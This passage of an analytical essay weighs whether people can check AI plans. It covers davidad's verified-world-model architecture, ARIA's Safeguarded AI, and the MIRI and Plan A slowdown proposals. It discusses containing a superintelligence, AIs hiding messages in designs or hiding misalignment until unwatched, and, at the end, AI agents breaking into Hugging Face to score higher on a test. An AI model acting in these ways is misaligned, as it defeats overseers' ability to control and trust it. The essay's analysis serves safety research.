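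This history can't refute Premise 1, that any strong plan people can check is one they could carry out without AI. People devised and carried out these plans without AI, so the plans fit the premise whether or not anyone could check them. But the history weakens Yudkowsky's main reason for the premise, that people can't work out all the results of an AI's plan. People couldn't work out all the results of these plans either, so that standard would rule out all four.

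People can check a plan that no individual understands, if checking means what people did in past projects. They divided the work among specialists, tested the parts and then the whole, looked for the worst thing that could go wrong, and changed course when the results were bad. People could check an AI's plan the same way if it came in parts that specialists could understand and its early stages could fail safely.

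The specialists in these projects, however, were mostly checking work that they or their colleagues had designed, so they knew why each part was there and could ask one another about it. An AI's plan would come from a planner that might know far more than any of them and might be hiding something. Their success with their own plans is therefore only modest evidence that they could check an AI's plan. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was the one case in which people had to rule out a worldwide disaster without a safe trial, and they had the advantage that the physicist who raised the danger was trying to help.

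The history also bears on Premise 2, that people have no plan they could carry out now that would end the acute risk period. None of these four projects would have ended it, so they aren't counterexamples, but they show that people can be too pessimistic about what they can achieve. By the mid-1960s, the conventional view was increasingly that no human disease could be eradicated. A smallpox vaccine had existed for more than 160 years by then, and the world mostly lacked coordination, better fieldwork and a small amount of money. If a good plan goes unused for a long time because governments aren't willing to carry it out, people may come to think it's impossible.

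Premise 2 is harder to dismiss when rivals gain by refusing to cooperate. A country that eradicated smallpox within its borders benefited even if its neighbors hadn't yet, and companies that gave up CFCs could sell substitutes. But a country that stopped building more powerful AI could fall behind any rival that secretly continued, so it would want good evidence that the others had stopped too.

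## AI systems with machine-checked limits

The overseers of Apollo and the smallpox campaign left most of the details to specialists they trusted. The Open Agency Architecture, a 2022 proposal by David Dalrymple (davidad), would let people do much the same with an AI they don't trust, by checking a model of the world and a list of harms instead of the plan itself. Dalrymple meant it to help end the acute risk period. If it worked, it would be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's conclusion, provided that "checking" a plan means confirming that it reaches stated goals and avoids stated harms.

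### How the architecture would work

The first component is a world model, a mathematical description used to predict what would happen if someone took a given action. AI systems would draft it from scientific data and existing theories. People would then review the model line by line, according to Kolly and Segerie in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that davidad proofread in 2023.

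People would also write a specification listing what the AI must achieve and which harms it must avoid. Other AI systems would look for gaps in it by describing futures that meet every requirement but that people would hate.

An untrusted AI would then search for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation that might arise. The policy could be a huge neural network whose workings nobody can follow. A computer program would try to prove that, if the world model is right, the policy stays within the specification. People would use the policy only if the proof succeeded, and only for a limited time.

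A commenter illustrated the idea with the toy task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without changing anything else of importance. People would build a model that covers everything from quantum chemistry to strawberries and plates. They would then write down the statement that a policy very probably does the task and nothing more, and the AI would have to supply a policy and a proof that the statement is true of it.

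This approach might avoid the problem in Yudkowsky's air-conditioner example, where the design relies on physics its readers don't know. davidad expects the world model to consist mostly of existing science, and the AI's superhuman ingenuity to go into engineering. The proof could then rest only on assumptions that people understand, even if it were far too long for anyone to read. The approach loses this advantage if the best plans depend on undiscovered science.

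### Checking against the worst case

People won't know which world model is right, so davidad would check each policy against many models. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance of serious harm, and people have three models they can't choose between. A policy has a 0.1% chance of causing the harm under the first model, 0.2% under the second and 2% under the third. The policy fails davidad's check because the check uses the highest of these estimates, 2%. It would pass if the check used their average, which is about 0.8%.

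In symbols, a policy *π* passes only if

max over *m* of *P*ₘ(harm | *π*) ≤ cap,

where *P*ₘ is the probability according to model *m*. Blends of the three models need no separate check. If people gave the models weights that added up to 1, the chance of harm would be a weighted average of 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%, which can't exceed 2%. The set of all such blends is an example of what mathematicians call a credal set.

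Judging policies by their worst case is especially useful against a planner that is looking for loopholes. For example, a policy might be harmless under 999 of 1,000 equally weighted models and certain to kill everyone under the last. Its average chance of harm is only 0.1%, so it would pass a check based on the average, and a hostile AI could search for such policies. A worst-case check would reject it, because its chance of harm under the last model is 100%.

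Adding models makes the check safer but also harder to pass. If even one far-fetched model predicts disaster whatever anyone does, every policy fails. If people leave out too many models, reality may be worse than any they included. The commenter who brought up strawberries thought that most of the difficulty lay in finding a set of models between these extremes, and that if one exists, somebody should be able to demonstrate it on a much smaller problem. The commenter reported that davidad agreed and planned to do so.

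A cap on all catastrophes could rule out even the policies that would help, because a rival developer might cause a catastrophe during the acute risk period while the AI does nothing. davidad would at first count only the harm that the AI's own actions add during a fixed period in which it builds "planetary-scale infrastructure".

### The four hypotheses

davidad presented the architecture as a plan that would work if four hypotheses were true.

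The *scientific sufficiency* hypothesis is that people can build a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period and that they can collectively understand as well as they understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie think it would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry upward, including an unknown share of the biosphere and of human civilization. It could omit more exotic physics, because a policy that passed the check would avoid risky experiments. They report that davidad expected the model to be one of humanity's biggest scientific projects, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. The hypothesis would look false if real events kept falling outside the ranges that carefully reviewed models allowed, or if nobody could understand the only accurate models.

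The *deontic sufficiency* hypothesis (deontic means concerning what is required or forbidden) holds that people can write a list of harms they understand, that avoiding everything on it would make human survival very likely, and that some feasible policy would do so. The list can be much simpler than a full account of what people value. In davidad's analogy, you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. The hypothesis fails if people can always find another future that avoids everything on the list and still ends in catastrophe, or if the list is so strict that no useful policy can satisfy it. For instance, a ban on raising anyone's risk of death would rule out building a hospital, because construction puts workers at risk.

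The *feasible model checking* hypothesis is that computers will be able to prove useful limits on what a highly capable policy would do, soon enough and cheaply enough for the relevant people to adopt the method. Untrusted AI could suggest where to look for a proof, because a bad suggestion would waste computing time but could not get a false proof accepted. Kolly and Segerie write that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that checks on AI systems that act in an environment still worked only in simple environments, such as Atari games. AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs in mathematics. The hypothesis would look false if, despite this progress, policies strong enough to matter never came with a proof of such limits.

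The last hypothesis, *time-bounded operation*, is that developers can train a capable AI to finish by a deadline without locking in anything that outlasts it. One method is to give the AI a negative reward for running past the deadline. This creates a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button, and even a perfect timer would not prevent harm before the deadline. Kolly and Segerie imagine a limit of about a week for the AI in charge and a minute for the narrow systems it directs, whereas davidad suggested some number of decades for the top-level policy. Researchers could test the hypothesis by checking whether trained systems use their allotted time to gain influence after the deadline, perhaps by building a successor.

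davidad wrote that if any of the hypotheses was false, people would find out before they deployed anything, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, where failure means that no proof arrives. It is less convincing for the first two hypotheses. A world model might pass every test and still lack a mechanism that nobody has thought of, and the proof would arrive anyway.

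### Guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA program

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues extended the idea to a family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each combines a world model and a safety specification with a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that outsiders can audit. The guarantee may be a proof that a harm can't happen according to the world model, or only an upper limit on its probability. The program that checks a proof needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

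Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone isn't enough, because a deceptive AI might recognize a test and behave well until it's over. They compare AI to bridges, which became safer as engineering theory improved. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research topic, but describes the world models it requires as "challenging to construct".

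Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a program called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. davidad directed the program until 2026, and it is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's output before anyone uses it.

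ARIA has since changed course several times. In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that ARIA would no longer fund a team to train specialized AI for the program, because davidad expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for that work went into general tools for modeling and proof. ARIA then canceled a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

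The program originally aimed to control how everyone deploys powerful AI, which might have helped to end the acute risk period. Nora Ammann, who succeeded davidad as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program will instead try to make society more resilient. This is meant to manage the risk period by making attacks less damaging while it lasts.

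The full world model is still a long way off. In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, davidad said the program had so far mostly funded theory and he expected some useful modeling tools at the end of 2027. In 2022 he estimated that the whole project would take five to ten years, which he now thinks is too late for it to be the way to avoid dangerous superintelligence.

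davidad has also given up on the political premise that everyone with enough compute to be dangerous would agree to use the architecture or something equivalent. Kolly and Segerie had already warned that the major laboratories would have to stop training larger models for at least a year while people built the system. davidad now considers such a slowdown politically infeasible, partly because China is trying to make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. He still thinks the approach is technically feasible, so his change of mind is mainly about time and politics. It lends little support to the claim that strong plans are too complex for people to check.

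davidad also thinks the danger is smaller than he used to. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In a dialogue with Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he explained that AI models seem to have learned a good deal about how to be good and wise from human writing. He expects that ordinary AI development will probably lead to systems that could end the acute risk period acceptably. He now hopes that many trustworthy AIs will form a coalition against rogue ones, and that they will use formal tools to prove things to one another.

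That would mean trusting the planners instead of checking their plans, so it needs strong evidence that the planners are trustworthy. davidad cites research suggesting that good behavior in one area tends to go with good behavior in others, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he gave this less weight than his "non empirical vibes".

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of bounded system in 2025. Their Scientist AI would have no goals and take no actions. It would develop theories to explain what it observed and answer questions with probabilities that reflected its uncertainty. People could use it to check another AI's plan by asking how likely the plan was to cause harm, then block the plan if the probability was too high. But its answers wouldn't come with a proof, and people would need a way to establish that training had produced a system without goals.

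### What the world model leaves out

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that these approaches haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers worked directly on the threats that worry them.

Andrew Dickson makes this case at greater length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a formal tool to check software for the Perseverance Mars lander. The tool could find errors in the code, but it couldn't rule out a broken transistor or a failed landing. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Living things are even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell,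 and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be vague and still be right. A model that predicts only that a machine will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that the machine won't catch fire. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned to beat most people after training in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs.

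Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. The model could instead list many things people might do, and the policy would have to be safe for all of them. This is cautious, but it can make the check very hard to pass. If the list covers every way a government might react to a plan, including nuclear war, no plan that depends on the government's restraint will pass.

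They also argue that a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably. That may be true, but the model could exist only inside the AI, in a form people can't read.

Small errors also add up over time. Suppose a policy is provably safe according to the model, and the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the policy then stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. With one step a day and an *ε* of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 99.9% for a week but only about 69% for ten years. Raising the ten-year figure to 99% would require an *ε* of about 1 in 360,000.

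This is a good reason to run a system for short periods and check it again before each one. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup when the two don't match. But the backup has to be able to return the situation to a safe state. It could slow down a power station, but it couldn't recall a billion microscopic machines that had already spread around the world.

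### Misreading the specification

The specification might be too long for people to understand. davidad concedes that people are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines, and that a statement of what people want is likely to be long. The mathematics for handling uncertainty might also be too hard to understand. Kolly and Segerie relay a claim that only three people in the world fully understood the version davidad wanted to use.

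He hopes the right concepts will turn out to be compact, and points out that organizations already review enormous formal texts. He says at least three people have reviewed each of Google's several billion lines of code. AI assistants could help by finding surprising consequences of a specification, but he warns that reading an AI's summary doesn't replace understanding the text.

The comparison with Google is encouraging about how much text people can review, but less so about how reliably they review it. Software companies often find and fix mistakes after release. Here, an AI would be searching for policies that satisfy the specification, and it might find one that fits the wording but not what its writers intended. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary life can stop tracking it once a capable system is trying to score well on it.

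People would still have far less to check than if they had to understand the policy itself, and they could write the specification before any hostile AI was involved. Ammann's program is developing tools for this, because once machines check the proofs, trust depends mostly on the specifications and assumptions behind them.

### Finding the policy

An AI capable of finding a policy that ends the acute risk period might be as dangerous as the AI people were trying to avoid. The commenter who discussed the strawberries wrote that finding such a policy could amount to building and aligning an AGI, and that whatever finds it will exploit any gap between the theorem's model and the world.

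davidad accepts that the AI may be dangerous. In the interview he compared it to uranium, which people can use if they keep it in a well-built containment vessel. He thinks engineers could build containers that a superintelligence couldn't escape for at least 20 or 30 years. He is more worried about what people would take out of the container, because an AI that can talk to them might persuade them to release it, and a design could have something hidden in it.

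His solution is to ask only questions with a single correct answer. Suppose people want a design for a face mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. Thousands of designs might qualify, and the AI could choose one with a hidden message in its surface. So people add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and then the most uniform curvature. The AI must prove that exactly one design ranks first. It can then only give that design or refuse, so it can't add anything of its own.

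Machine-checked limits are a strong answer to deception, but they apply to few problems. davidad guesses that tasks for which people could write the required specifications produce about 5 to 12% of GDP. Those tasks don't obviously include deciding how to stop every AI developer on Earth, since people would have to define the best way to do that before asking an AI for it.

The container also confines only the AI that searches for the policy. In the original architecture, people would eventually release the policy itself, which might be almost as capable as that AI. Their protection would then depend on the proof, and therefore on the world model and the specification.

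### Tasks that look narrow enough

Making a system easier to verify usually means reducing what it can do, so these proposals face Yudkowsky's safe-but-useless tradeoff. One method is to have an AI turn part of what it knows into ordinary code that people or machines can check. *The Singapore Consensus* compares this to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognize their own mother. An AI's knowledge of how to steer world politics may be similarly hard to write down.

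But useful systems can be narrow. davidad suggests a factory, managed by a superintelligence, that makes other factories for protective masks. People wouldn't need to predict everything the managing AI thought about, only to verify that the machines could make masks and couldn't make drones. Dalrymple and colleagues list several other tasks with fairly short specifications:

| Task | What people would specify | What would remain unsolved |
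|---|---|---|
| Rewrite critical software | The program does its job and has none of the listed kinds of flaw | Developers could still build dangerous AI |
| Restrict DNA synthesizers | The machine can't make certain pathogens | Pathogens that nobody has listed |
| Enforce limits in data centers | No unauthorized programs, and no use above a compute cap | Data centers outside the system |
| Build restricted AI chips | The chip works only in permitted places or until a set date | Older chips, and chips from other makers |

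The best evidence so far comes from software. In a program run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, components verified by mathematical proof, such as a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood tests by expert attackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much expert labor to be practical for large systems, but AI could supply that labor.

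The DNA example shows that the difficulty of proving safety depends heavily on how narrow the question is. Dickson points out that proving a sequence harmless would take something like a simulation of a whole human body. A reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested something much easier, a synthesizer that can't make certain known pathogens. People could specify that limit today, but it wouldn't protect against a pathogen an AI had just invented.

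Data centers and chips bear most directly on the acute risk period, and the rules for them could be short enough for officials to read. Proofs about software aren't enough on their own, because attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. Chips would need tamper protection as well as correct code.

Premise 1 is weakest for plans built on tasks like these, where an AI supplies labor or clever engineering and people already know what they want to verify. None of these tasks would end the acute risk period alone. A chip with a provable limit does not restrain a developer who can buy one without it, so governments would also have to agree on which chips companies may make and who may use them.

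## Negotiated slowdowns as plans that people can read

Governments could agree to restrict chips, and much else, without asking an AI for a plan. Two groups have written detailed plans for how the United States and China might lead the world in slowing AI down. Neither plan needs an AI to invent anything first, and an official could read either one in a few days. The plans are therefore a good test of Premise 2, the claim that people have no plan they could carry out now that would end the acute risk period.

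### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025, and a conference version followed in 2026. The full report is more than fifty pages long, but MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles in a few pages. Countries that signed would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. Most of the other articles are meant to make that promise believable.

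The main limits are on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. Post-training means further training of an existing model.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and an international technical body monitors it |
| Post-training above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
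| Any training above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

Nobody would be allowed to keep chips totalling more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility either. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. If each chip performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the main limit only slowly.

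Better training methods would soon weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so governments would soon have to monitor those too. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

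This is why the draft also restricts research. Scientists could still work on self-driving cars or medical diagnosis, but not on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so inspectors could interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

A reader can follow all of this without knowing whether it will work. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI, so Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits. Nobody knows how governments will behave over decades, either. But governments could introduce the agreement in stages, so that an early failure would probably not be disastrous. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by counting their own chips. Later they would warn each other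 of major training runs and test verification methods together, and only then accept binding limits.

Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, think the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They add that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because the draft mostly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models. If a developer already had an AI that could do most AI research on its own, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive.

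### Whether MIRI has contradicted itself

MIRI now recommends a plan anyone can read. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's pessimistic argument, because he was arguing about plans that come from an AI and exempted anything people can do without one. He also wrote in 2022 that restraint would only postpone the danger unless progress in chips and software both stopped worldwide, and the MIRI draft is an attempt to stop both. Someone who believes that people could never check a superintelligence's plan can support a treaty for that reason.

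The draft is harder to reconcile with Premise 2. If it would work, the premise holds only because governments are unwilling to adopt it. MIRI points out that political will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", perhaps because of a crisis or a near miss. A premise that rests on unwillingness could therefore be overturned within a month, which makes it much weaker than one that rests on the limits of human understanding.

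A better reply for a defender of Premise 2 is that the agreement only delays superintelligence, so it isn't a plan that ends the acute risk period. That is reasonable, but anyone who makes this reply needs to explain what would end the period and whether people could check it.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 90-page story about the years 2027 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen led the work with five co-authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group. Plan A would let AI keep improving under supervision, whereas MIRI would halt progress toward superintelligence.

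Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarizes the story. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. They stop all new training for about a year while each side satisfies itself that the other isn't hiding much compute. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

- *Buy time.* Countries avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and let research advance at a more ordinary pace.
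- *Make research transparent.* Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private.
- *Spread AI widely.* Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly.
- *Keep progress reversible.* If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centers built since it began.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI equals the best human experts in every field by the mid-2030s, and the countries pause there. The plan relies mainly on containment for safety at this level. The AIs work in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Meanwhile, billions of these AIs work on alignment.

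Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they hand over what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. An AI might control the nuclear missiles, for instance, and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while elected leaders still set ordinary policy. By the end of the handover, people could no longer shut the AIs down.

Plan A's authors don't think it is likely to happen, or especially safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, while Hamamoto reports a range of 3–15% from one of the plan's supplements. Even if governments adopt the plan, Kokotajlo expects roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Several of his co-authors are gloomier, with individual estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under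 Plan A ranging from 70% to 81%.

A 15% risk would meet Yudkowsky's lenient threshold but not the stricter one from Scher and colleagues. Plan A recommends this course because it considers the likelier alternatives worse. Hamamoto gives these estimates for plans that the United States might attempt from early 2029. The chances of avoiding a takeover come from co-author Eli Lifland, who says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers.

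| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a verified international deal | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage Chinese projects and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

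The authors also describe a stricter Plan S, for "shut it all down", which resembles the MIRI draft. Countries would halt frontier development indefinitely and ban research into better algorithms. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, and they concede that it is simpler and so harder for well-meaning regulators to get wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, and by then alignment researchers would have made less progress without better AIs to study and work with.

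### What would have to happen before the pause could end

Neither group intends its pause to be permanent, and if the danger returned when the pause ended, the pause would only have extended the acute risk period. Each plan therefore depends on whatever would make it safe to build superintelligence by then.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years and a consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious project that the whole world could monitor. People would therefore have to judge an alignment method before anyone had used it on a superintelligence. But they would have decades to do so, and if people devised the methods, no AI would be trying to deceive them. MIRI's conditions are therefore demanding but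 not obviously hopeless.

Plan A's exit depends much more on AI. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade without AI help. He finds it plausible that a billion honest, aligned, human-level AIs working at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years. These AIs would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each year. If a million people shared the job of checking it, each would have to review 100,000 researcher-years annually.

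People couldn't read all that, so they would have to have some AIs review other AIs' work, or ask for a result compact enough to check. Astral Codex Ten describes a best case in which today's systems are replaced by a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about. Somebody would still have to specify what the proof should establish, which was also the hard part of davidad's proposal.

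Plan A is therefore easy to read partly because nobody has written its hardest step yet. An official can check the rules for declaring chips in 2029, but can't yet check the argument for trusting the AIs in 2040. Kokotajlo himself warns that misaligned AIs could understand their situation and hide their misalignment by behaving well until they no longer need to. If checking a plan requires checking its hardest step, people can't yet check Plan A.

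Still, postponing the hard step could make it easier. The reviewers of the late 2030s wouldn't have a rival six months behind them. They could deliberately create misaligned AIs in a sealed laboratory to learn how they behave. The AIs they relied on would be about as capable as the best people, so Yudkowsky's worry about deals between AIs might not apply. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan also lets countries extend the pause indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. So the reviewers would have to establish, over several years, that one somewhat more capable system was safe, which is a much smaller task than checking a superintelligence's plan for the whole world before a rival catches up.

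Scher and colleagues doubt that even this would work. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they worry that the AIs would be either too weak for the job or too dangerous. Developers may also fail to align or control even the weaker ones. They accept that automated alignment research might succeed if developers were far more careful than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

A halt could also end once the people who check plans have become more capable. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* lists human intelligence enhancement as a possible condition for ending a Plan S halt, along with lie detectors and uploads (working copies of human minds on computers). A reader responding to the project's announcement argued that the extra time should be used for enhancement, just as a drunk person should sober up before making an irreversible decision. Enhancement would enlarge the set of plans that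 people can check, which is *C* in Yudkowsky's argument.

One Plan A author replied that enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster, and thought it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by a large amount in less than 30 years. A small group of very capable reviewers might be enough, but they would have to grow up first, and everyone else would have to trust them. Any exit that relies on enhancing people therefore needs a halt lasting decades.

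### What happens if the agreement breaks down

Astral Codex Ten points out some discouraging examples from arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but their successor, New START, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program barely lasted two years.

Small differences in an agreement's yearly risk of collapse greatly affect its chance of surviving for decades. If the risk is 8% a year (an invented figure), the agreement has a 43% chance of surviving ten years but only an 8% chance of surviving thirty. If the risk is 2% a year, it has a 55% chance of surviving thirty. Plan A needs about a decade, whereas waiting for a generation of smarter people might take three decades or more, so someone who expects treaties to be fragile has good reason to prefer Plan A.

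Two failures are weak evidence of how fragile such a treaty would be. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modeled part of its draft, has been in force since 1970. Plan A lists historical rates of breakdown as a subject that needs more research. Kokotajlo also thinks governments would have stronger reasons to stick to an AI deal than to a nuclear one. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home, but he considers both real dangers with AI. He prefers to compare an AI deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two countries planned operations together even as Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project.

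A breakdown could also leave the world worse off than if it had never paused. Compute would keep accumulating under Plan A, and Kokotajlo says that countries that resumed racing might have 10 or even 100 times as much. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this "dry tinder". AI Futures Project estimates that cutting compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same relation holds in reverse, ten times as much compute would shorten a year-long explosion to about two months.

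That is the reason for the fourth principle. In the story, America builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so each country's new data centers are exposed to the other's military. If the deal collapses, both countries lose that compute. This arrangement is called "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

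A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan doubts that it would deter countries in the same way. A country that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage unrelated to safety. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but only experts, who often disagree, could judge whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Governments might therefore fail to act when they should, or act when they shouldn't.

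Countries could limit compute and let algorithms improve, which would avoid a buildup of chips that could speed up AI development if the agreement collapsed. One contributor to the project prefers this and thinks that heavy restrictions on chips could provide 15–30 more years in many cases. But hidden projects could use the better algorithms, and nobody can take back an algorithm once it has leaked. Plan A instead lets compute grow, because governments can destroy a data center. MIRI would restrict both but let existing chips keep running. Scher and colleagues concede that a country might then break the agreement before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use.

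MIRI's draft requires a country to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and lets the others make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. This is sensible for an orderly departure, but a government that wanted to race would have good reason to skip the notice.

### Efficient algorithms

Any plan based on large data centers could fail if someone found a way to train superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter on Plan A thinks researchers probably will find one. Plan A calls for total transparency, but the commenter proposes nearly the opposite, making it a crime to share advanced AI research without permission, much as governments restrict publication about nuclear weapons.

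Kokotajlo and his colleagues do want to slow work on algorithms, but they worry that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter saw a different problem with secrecy. If Chinese officials sat in American laboratories and American officials sat in Chinese ones, both governments would learn of any dangerous algorithm, and either could then run it in secret. (Whether people could detect and stop such hidden projects is a separate question.)

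The strength of the objection depends on how researchers improve algorithms. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on big experiments would slow it considerably. But the remaining 10% could matter a lot over several decades. AI Futures Project treats this as an open question and says that if regulating algorithms doesn't work, governments may need to limit compute as a whole.

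### Who decides what is safe

The same critic complains that Plan A covers at length how countries could watch each other but says very little about how they would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it's fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that countries make agreements largely to avoid this kind of bargaining, and that neither government would give the other such power over its economy without knowing how disputes would end.

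Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly accept a better suggestion. He also thinks that open research and a shared fear of losing compute would improve on the present, even if governments had to improvise in each case. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign.

MIRI's draft includes more of the missing decision procedures. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The technical body could adjust most definitions unless the council objected, and its director could change important limits for up to thirty days in an emergency. If the two countries couldn't agree, the existing prohibitions would stay in place.

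That default also makes the MIRI plan easier to check. An inspector can establish whether a training run used more than 10²⁴ operations without judging whether the resulting AI is trustworthy. Under Plan A, regulators have to make that judgment repeatedly as capabilities rise. But the MIRI plan only postpones that judgment, because the council would eventually have to agree that lifting the halt was safe. A country tired of waiting could also withdraw.

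### The politics of late 2026

Whether either plan is now available depends mainly on governments, and the politics changed quickly in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI company employees who called for pacing in July included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. That month, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

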